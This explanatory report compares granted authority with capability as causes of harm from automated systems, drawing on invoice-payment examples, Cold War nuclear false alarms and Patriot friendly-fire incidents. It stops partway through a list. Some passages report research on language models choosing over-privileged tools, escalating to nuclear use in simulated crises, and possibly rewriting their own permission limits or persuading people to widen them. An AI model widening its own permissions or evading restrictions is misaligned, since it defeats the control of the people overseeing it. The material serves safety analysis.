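# Granted authority and intelligence as causes of harm from automated systems

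## What authority and intelligence mean in an automated system

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person performing every step. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, share-trading programs, missile batteries and AI agents (programs built on a language model that operate other software on someone's behalf). All of them fail sometimes, and usually the failure does little harm. But Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and automated selling contributed to the flash crash on US stock markets in 2010, though few people would have called those machines intelligent.

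Accidents like these bear on a disagreement about what makes artificial intelligence dangerous. Some people expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable. Others focus on what people permit the systems to do, and point out that a crude program in control of a bank account can lose more money than a brilliant one that only answers questions. The two sides often misunderstand each other because everyday words such as "powerful" and "autonomous" cover both ability and permission.

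### Six terms, applied to a program that pays invoices

For example, a company might use a program to pay its bills. Suppliers email their invoices, and the program reads each one, checks it against the order and pays it through a connection to the company's bank.

Capability is what the program can do when given the chance, such as read a smudged scan or notice that a supplier has billed twice for one delivery. It is the measurable side of intelligence. Propensity is how the program tends to behave. Two programs may be equally good at noticing that a bill does not match its order, yet one holds the bill for a clerk and the other pays it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make the same distinction, defining a capability as something a system can do under ideal conditions and a propensity as something it tends to do in real use.

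Authority means the actions that a person or organisation has permitted the system to take without further approval. For a program that pays bills, this might be any payment up to $1,000. Access means the actions the system can technically carry out. If the program's bank login works for transfers of any size, its access far exceeds its authority. An affordance is a tool, connection or resource through which the system can affect the world, such as the bank connection or a mailbox. Autonomy is how long and how far the program acts without a person deciding each step. It might run alone all night, or wait for a clerk to press a button after every bill.

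The word "capability" has a second meaning that can confuse readers of the older literature. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) uses it for an unforgeable digital ticket that proves its holder may use some object. In this report's terms, that ticket is a form of authority.

### Permission on paper, access and influence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid order to a stockbroker but may not place it. The paper treats the owner's grant as a ceiling. The agent's authority at any moment lies at or below that ceiling, and neither its skill nor its assigned role raises it. This rule defines what the agent is permitted to do, but whether the order stays unplaced depends on something outside the agent blocking it. An enforced limit is a bound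 that separate machinery applies whatever the system decides. For example, a company handbook's rule against payments over $1,000 is authority on paper, and it becomes an enforced limit if the bank rejects larger transfers.

A system can also have permission to do something without the means to do it. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that has permission to publish posts on a social media site but no connection to the site, so it cannot post until someone connects it.

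Influence over people is harder to define. Suppose the company removes the bank connection, so that the program only recommends payments and a clerk makes them. The program now has no formal authority to pay anyone, but if the clerk approves every recommendation without reading it, very little has changed. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework that ExxonMobil staff wrote for the company's own AI agents, similarly notes that systems that only advise can still degrade human decisions by giving bad advice.

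Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic reads this as a sign that review can become a habit, though it also thinks most of the prompts concern safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how closely people review.

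Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, collect these strands into a list of what shapes a system's effective power. They write it as

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

where *c* stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for delegated authority and *k* for coordination and coupling with other systems. The last symbol, *η*, covers the surroundings: the environment, the institutions and the controls. It looks like a formula, but Sienicki and Sienicki say expressly that it is not a calibrated one. They do not specify the function *F*, they do not require every factor to be present, and they do not assume that more of any factor means more risk. Nor does power amount to harm. Someone explaining an accident still has to show how the system exercised its influence and why the safeguards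 failed. The list is most useful as a check on explanations that mention only *c* or only *d*.

### Two comparisons

The natural way to work out how much authority and capability each contributed to a given harm is to change one while holding the other constant.

The first comparison keeps the system the same and changes its permissions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake that stays on the screen as text in a chat can become a deleted file or an unintended transfer when the same kind of model operates live software. Developers can also make this comparison deliberately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sketches five versions of one example agent handling the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The versions differ in how much the user takes part, while the model's capability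 stays constant. Users also change how much freedom a system has. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, which found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant it more freedom.

The second comparison keeps permissions fixed and varies capability. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, where they gave eleven language models the same 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with modest powers and three with broader ones, and any of the six could complete it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used a broader tool before trying all the modest ones in 64.9% of cases. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did so in under 10%.

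The permissions were identical, so the difference must come from the models, though not necessarily from their capability. The modest tools were enough for every task, so the test measures a model's propensity to pick one sufficient tool over another. Yang and colleagues suggest that general capability, training in tool use and safety training could all play a part. Replacing one model with another usually changes several of these at once, which makes the second comparison harder to interpret than the first.

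Both comparisons also require distinguishing what causes a failure from what makes it large. When the invoice program reads $900.00 as $90,000, a weakness in capability causes the failure. Its size depends on the payment limit, how many bills the program misreads in the same way before someone notices, and whether the company can get the money back. Zheng and colleagues use reversibility in this sense. A programmer can undo an agent's change to stored source code, but nobody can undo a command that an agent has already carried out in an industrial chemical process.

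Authority affects how many errors get through as well as how large they are. When a system can pay without approval, each error costs more, and more errors get through because the clerk who might have caught the misreading is no longer involved.

### A worked example

Suppose the program makes 10,000 payments a day, gets one in 10,000 wrong, and may pay at most $1,000 at a time. Suppose also that a wrong payment loses at most the amount sent. On average there is one error a day, and the expected loss is at most

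10,000 × 1/10,000 × $1,000 = $1,000 a day.

Now the company buys a program that makes a tenth as many errors, and the ceiling on expected loss falls to $100 a day. This encourages the finance director to raise the limit to $1 million per payment, which raises the ceiling to $100,000 a day.

| Errors | Limit of $1,000 per payment | Limit of $1 million per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 a day | $1,000,000 a day |
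| 1 in 100,000 | $100 a day | $100,000 a day |

Each row of the table shows the first comparison, and each column shows the second. A tenfold improvement in accuracy offsets only a tenfold rise in the limit, but the finance director raised the limit a thousandfold.

These are maximum losses, and the actual loss could be much lower. If the company's bills rarely exceed $500, most errors will cost a few hundred dollars under either limit. The higher limit matters when the program makes a large error, such as misplacing a decimal point.

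An average also doesn't show whether losses are spread out or arrive all at once. Suppose the original program's errors all come from a faulty software update that, once in 10,000 days, spoils every payment for a whole day. The error rate is still one in 10,000 and the expected loss is still at most $1,000 a day, but the bad day itself can cost $10 million. The size of the loss then depends on the time to stop, which is the interval between the start of a fault and the moment the system stops acting. At 10,000 payments a day, if the staff need an hour to notice the fault and cut the bank connection, about 417 payments go out, worth up to $417,000.

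### Where the sum fails

The calculation treats the error rate and the limit as fixed numbers. That is reasonable when a program's mistakes are accidents, but not when a system can choose which errors to make, whether because its objectives are flawed or because a fraudster has learned to steer it. The error rate of one in 10,000 then no longer applies. Every payment can be wrong and at the full limit, and a large theft can be split into fifty transfers of $1,000. Only the system's authority still bounds the loss. The number of payments multiplied by the limit gives a maximum of $10 million a day under the lower limit and $10 billion under the higher.

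The second breakdown is more fundamental, because a limit doesn't constrain a system that can change it. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975 by asking whether a user called O'Hara can read file X. An answer has to cover whether O'Hara may open the file, whether he may change the rule on who opens it, whether he may change the rule on who changes that rule, and so on. For the invoice program, this means checking whether its login can edit the settings file that holds the $1,000 limit, or create a second login that can.

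A system's capability also affects whether limits on its permissions hold. A weak program will probably leave a badly protected settings file alone, while a strong one might find and change it. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting permissions today, but they think it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade people to grant them more permissions or get around the restrictions in unforeseen ways. If this forecast is right, the first comparison applies only while a system cannot rewrite its own permissions, because after that they no longer determine how much harm it can do.

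*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a more capable delegate faces different decisions from those its principal would have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A principal deciding whether to delegate must therefore compare performance on two different sets of problems. For example, a company with a very good invoice program may soon have it negotiating prices with suppliers, and its error rate on invoices is a poor guide to how well it will negotiate.

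### Least privilege, and authority matched to ability

The standard engineering way to limit a program's authority is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. A program that pays small bills, for example, does not need permission to edit suppliers' bank details. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. A companion principle, separation of privilege, requires two keys held separately, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes. One login might prepare a payment and another release it, so that a single mistake is not enough to send a wrong payment. Saltzer and Schroeder thought such principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules.

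Stix and colleagues acknowledge that least privilege makes systems less useful, and they expect pressure to relax the limits to grow as systems improve. Least privilege also gives incomplete protection when a task needs some broad tools. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, temporary failures led models to use broader tools. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in 5 cases, but turned to one in 35 cases after trying two narrower ones. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models with each tool labelled by its level of privilege. On the best-performing combination of model and prompt, labels plus an instruction to prefer low privilege raised the share of tasks completed without a broader tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as a low-effort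 complement to enforcement, not a replacement.

Research on highly automated cars offers a different rule, that no driver or machine should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. Ability includes the time and tools to act as well as skill. In a sudden emergency, a human driver may react too slowly to steer, so under this rule control should pass to the car. The designers of one such system still let the driver override the car in an emergency because the law required it, knowing that this gave the driver more authority than ability.

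This suggests a third answer, that harm may come from giving a system more authority than it has the ability to handle, rather than from authority or capability alone. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, an agent's tested capability sets the highest level of autonomy it may receive, and the risk assessment can only lower that level. Ability has to be judged in the place where the system will be used. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that being fit to work unattended in a warehouse does not qualify a machine to do so in a care home.

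Most engineers would probably accept the answer as a minimum, but it has two weaknesses. First, a system can pass a test of ability and still be dangerous. A highly accurate program with a $1 million limit might pass any such test and still carry an expected loss of up to $100,000 a day, and a very able system with a bad propensity would also pass. Second, after an accident people can always say that the machine had more authority than it could handle. That claim is meaningful only if someone measured the machine's ability beforehand, under the conditions in which it then had to work.

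## False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems, 1979 to 1995

The computers in nuclear early-warning systems of the 1970s and 1980s were crude by modern standards and had almost no authority. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union allowed them to launch weapons. They still had a great deal of influence, and several times they falsely reported an attack to people who had only minutes to respond.

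US warnings came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent them to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to command posts at the Pentagon and a backup site. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three stages of response. Duty officers first hold a missile display conference to look at the data. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers and starts measures to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference then brings in the president, who alone can order a launch.

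In 1979, U.S. command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest of three levels of alert conference, and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America. As of October 1980, they had never convened a missile attack conference, the highest level.

### A test scenario on live screens, November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter, in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that a simulated attack written for testing had entered the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was already running in a test of NORAD's computers when it crossed to the live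 screens. Nobody established how it crossed. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Ten fighters took off in response to the alarm, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Other accounts contradict him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their planes, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown was closest to the events, but he was also writing to reassure the president.

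SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, and within a minute officers there noticed that it did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200-odd submarine missiles on the display. Brown says the officers had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

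Meanwhile, the warning had reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, by telephone. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, Brzezinski heard first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. He believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation and was convinced that the country had to hit back. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story, so the timings may not be exact.

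### The failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications device began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence of false displays. SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and six minutes after the first false display it showed 2,020. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and it later showed 220 that had supposedly landed already. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no attack.

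SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. In under two minutes, the crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. The warning computer had no authority over bombers, but these instructions made its output work much like an order. SAC later changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to check NORAD's figures against data directly from the sensors.

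The Pentagon's duty officer also convened a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater report that all the posts believed by then that the data were wrong, and that the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

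Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. A program change meant to catch a repeat did not do so in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence in which Brown later reported that the suspect 46-cent chip would not fail again under test.

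### What a second sensor adds

The American system relied on satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars, which track the missile itself. Because they detect different things, a fault or natural event that causes a false alarm in one should not usually cause one in the other.

The protection can be very large. Suppose a satellite and a radar each raise one false alarm a year, at random, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. The alarms overlap if the radar's begins no more than ten minutes before or after the satellite's, which is a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of an overlap in any one year is

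20 / 525,600 ≈ 1 / 26,280,

or about one coincidence in 26,000 years. If each sensor instead raises ten false alarms a year, there are a hundred times as many pairs that could overlap, and the interval falls to about 263 years.

Both figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Suppose one in a hundred of each sensor's false alarms comes from something they share, such as a computer that processes both signals. Those alarms would appear on both sensors at once, so a joint false alarm would occur about once a century, even if each sensor gave only one false alarm a year. That is some 260 times as often as if the sensors failed independently. A better satellite or radar would not prevent these joint alarms, because the fault is in what the sensors share.

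The check worked during a false alarm on 3 October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, describes being woken at four in the morning after one of three West Coast radars reported, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact passed, and the duty officer did not raise the alarm further. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

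In November 1979, a simulation put a complete attack on NORAD's display, so anyone who could see only that display had no independent data to check it against. Officers elsewhere caught the error because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD. According to Hart and Goldwater, only the satellites and the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles fed all four command posts directly, and the other three posts received everything else through NORAD.

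Requiring two sensors to agree also makes a system more likely to miss a real attack. If each sensor detects 95% of real attacks, and their misses are independent, both will detect only about 90%. Agreement does not help when the sensors are right but people misunderstand what the sensors have detected. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles in a training exercise, and a threat assessment conference met because one of them seemed for a few minutes to be heading for North America.

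### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

The Soviet satellite network, Oko, had formally entered service only in December 1982. On the night of 26 September 1983, its software signalled a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. In the reconstruction in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the crew checked the equipment and programs and found no malfunction, but the operators could also see the satellite's picture, which did not confirm a launch. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported that he judged the alarm false.

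Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and that a real one would involve more missiles. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that people starting a war "don't start it with only five missiles." He also knew that the system was new and prone to false alarms. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

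Podvig thinks the computer had probably sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically before Petrov judged it false, whereas popular accounts say Petrov saved the world by refusing to pass it on. Podvig also thinks others would probably have recognised the error without him, and finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering acting on the alarm. The national leadership held the authority to launch, and almost certainly no single person could give the order alone.

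A similar accident to the NORAD test accident happened in the Soviet Union in January 1978. Without telling his superiors, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

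### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian early-warning radar correctly detected the rocket, but it was mistaken for a possible missile attack. Some Russian accounts compare its path to that of an American Trident missile, which could have exploded at high altitude to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators. Russian officers soon saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

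Sources still disagree about how far the alarm travelled. President Boris Yeltsin told the press afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to contact his generals and follow the rocket with them. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the competing accounts, one of which calls the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig rated the danger three out of ten. He doubts that the briefcase was active that day, and cites some evidence that officials demonstrated it to Yeltsin the day after. Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, standard procedure would have allowed him and his commanders to issue at most what Podvig calls a preliminary command.

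### Launch on warning and Perimeter

In peacetime, Podvig writes, Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the preliminary command opened the channels that could transmit one. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leadership decided whether to launch. A false alarm could at worst trigger the preliminary command, because a satellite or radar error would not produce the explosions.

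Launch on warning means ordering retaliation on sensor data alone, without waiting for a warhead to land. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and a submarine's missile can take much less. The president keeps all of the formal authority under such a policy, but he must choose when the alarm sounds, and most of what he knows comes from it. If he waits for better evidence, he may lose some of the weapons he would use. Odom said of the October 1979 alarm that the White House could have connected Carter at once, but only to data too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

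Specialists disagree about how far the Soviet Union relied on launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* states that the whole Soviet command system was built on it. Podvig argues that it was technically possible but that planners considered and rejected it as the main strategy, partly because Soviet radars gave too little notice. His account is more detailed and draws on participants and Soviet documents, though he warns that the record is fragmentary. Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed for launch on warning since 2020. The analyst Bruce Blair argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans adopted an option to launch under attack. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, urged the American and Russian presidents to give up launch on warning together.

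Through Perimeter, the Soviet system often called the Dead Hand, the leadership delegated the launch decision in advance to officers in a bunker, rather than to a machine. A preliminary command authorised a reserve command post to use the system if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central post were gone. The system used command missiles that could send launch orders directly to individual silos, bypassing the normal chain of command.

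The system delegated less to machines than its nickname suggests. Soviet officials discussed a mode in which the reserve post would issue the order automatically once the conditions were met, perhaps with no person involved. Documents from the 1980s show that the idea lacked support among leaders and that the system never ran that way. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the officers had. Blair was still uneasy that so few people, with so much automation around them, could send the order.

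### Normal accidents and the case that the checks worked

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. This is because their parts interact in ways nobody anticipates and are tightly coupled, meaning the links between them are so fast or direct that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices can increase the risk, since each one adds parts and new ways to fail.

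Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), including the alarms of 1979 and 1980. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false warnings resulted from deeper design problems, while officials preferred to blame a chip or a tape. The outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been more tense.

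The June 1980 alarms fit Perrow's theory well. The message that turned into a false attack warning was sent to check that the warning lines worked. The search for the cause of the first alarm set off the second, and a plane took off because an officer was trying to end the incident. The 1979 alarm has a more ordinary explanation. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. A separate test site set up after the alarm cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

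A rival school, associated with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, studied organisations that run hazardous technology with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and learning from mistakes. On this view, the false alarms are evidence of success. Hart and Goldwater, writing before either school had taken shape, concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people caught the machines' errors. There was also some learning between alarms, as NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980.

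The record is evidence that the checks were good, but it doesn't establish that they were good enough. The command posts evaluated 147 possible threats from January 1979 to June 1980, and none led to a nuclear launch. If those cases were alike and independent, zero failures in 147 rules out, at the usual 95% level, only a failure rate above about 2% per case, which would mean two failures a year at roughly 100 cases a year. The true risk was surely far lower, because most of the cases were probably easy and many further checks stood between a misjudgment and a launch. But the evidence for that lower risk comes from the design of the system, which is what Sagan criticizes. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if it had begun with stray data.

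### Would a more capable judge help?

Better software would probably have prevented the 1983 alarm, in which the warning system mistook sunlight for missile launches. It would have helped less in 1979, when NORAD's display showed a realistic simulation of an attack. Greater intelligence could not have given someone who saw only that display the sensor readings that showed there was no attack. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon needed a second source of data more than a better analysis of the display.

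Reliability may also make operators less likely to question an error, because they will trust a system that errs once in 20 years more than one that errs every month. Podvig counts the poor reputation of Soviet warning equipment among the things that kept people safe, because operators expected it to be wrong. But under time pressure, operators can defer even to flawed machines, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

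*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models behave in simulated crises. Eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 kinds of action that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, was the most violent. This suggests a difference in propensity more than in capability, although the base model also needed different prompts.

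*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed markedly on some. The models' behaviour changed little when the researchers described the human players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

Newer models were not reliably restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because a real warning leaves little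 time to decide.

These experiments measure how models bargain and escalate. None of them gives a model a warning of incoming missiles alongside satellite images that show none, so they don't show whether it would have judged the alarm false, as Petrov did. They do suggest that a model can be good at strategic reasoning without being cautious. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he believed nobody would start a nuclear war with only a few missiles, and a model that treats nuclear use as an ordinary move has less reason to believe that.

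### What the United States and China have said

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

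The 2022 wording covers more than the Lima statement because it includes the information that reaches the president. People kept control of the launch decision during all four alarms, so the handling of each would have complied with the Lima statement. The problems arose earlier, in the information people received from the machines and in the steps that followed automatically.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. In its account of the talks, China called for always keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included that agreement in its written statements afterwards, according to Voice of America's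 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

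## Patriot missiles and friendly fire, 2003 and after

The Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Unlike the early-warning computers of the Cold War, it can respond to an attack as well as report one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a battery whose radar had locked onto his jet.

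### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station for its crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows its path as a "track". It classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other target by comparing its speed, height and other features with stored criteria. The battery also sends a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer with the right code. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct answer shows that an aircraft is friendly, but no answer is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its equipment may be broken.

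*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Switching modes changes the system's authority but not its capability.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of all kinds, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement. The Army came out of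 the war confident in the results.

In 2003 the Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait again had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Just before midnight British time on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

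The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

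The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the aircrew. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the Patriot battery, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery's crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left the battery with Mode 4 as its only means of identifying an aircraft. The Mode 1 codes might not have helped, since a power failure could have disabled both modes. A data link would have given the battery's crew information that did not depend on the Tornado's equipment.

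The computer treats the lack of an IFF reply as one of the signs of a missile, so the fault helped to produce the wrong classification. The missing reply also left the crew with nothing to contradict that classification. As with the NORAD display in 1979, the people making the judgement had no independent check on what the screen showed.

The crew had followed the rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence says they launched the missile but does not give the system's operating mode, so it is unclear whether they approved the shot or simply did not stop it.

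### The F-16, 24 March 2003

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured no one, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* thought the pilot might have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one, and defended the decision to shoot.

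StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop it from firing. But StrategyPage gives no source for this, and the official accounts don't mention it. The established mistake was made by the pilot, who had the authority to fire but only a radar warning to go on.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

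After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready. Standby enforced this limit until someone lifted it without realising what would happen.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, there was no missile, and the track came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead,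 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

A battery in automatic mode could not fire while its launchers were on standby, but once they were ready, it would fire at a target it classified as a missile unless someone intervened. The director made the launchers ready in the belief that firing would still require a further decision, but the battery was already in automatic mode and needed no further order.

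The accounts differ on what the computer got wrong. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, had earlier described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a military finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The television reporter Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, asked whether chronic faults had contributed to White's death. In an account preserved in the AI Incident Database, Riggs describes some false missile tracks that matched no real object and others that were American aircraft, so both kinds of error evidently occurred. Riggs also recalls a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into a command post and shouting at the operators not to shoot.

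### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. The panel found three main weaknesses behind the friendly fire:

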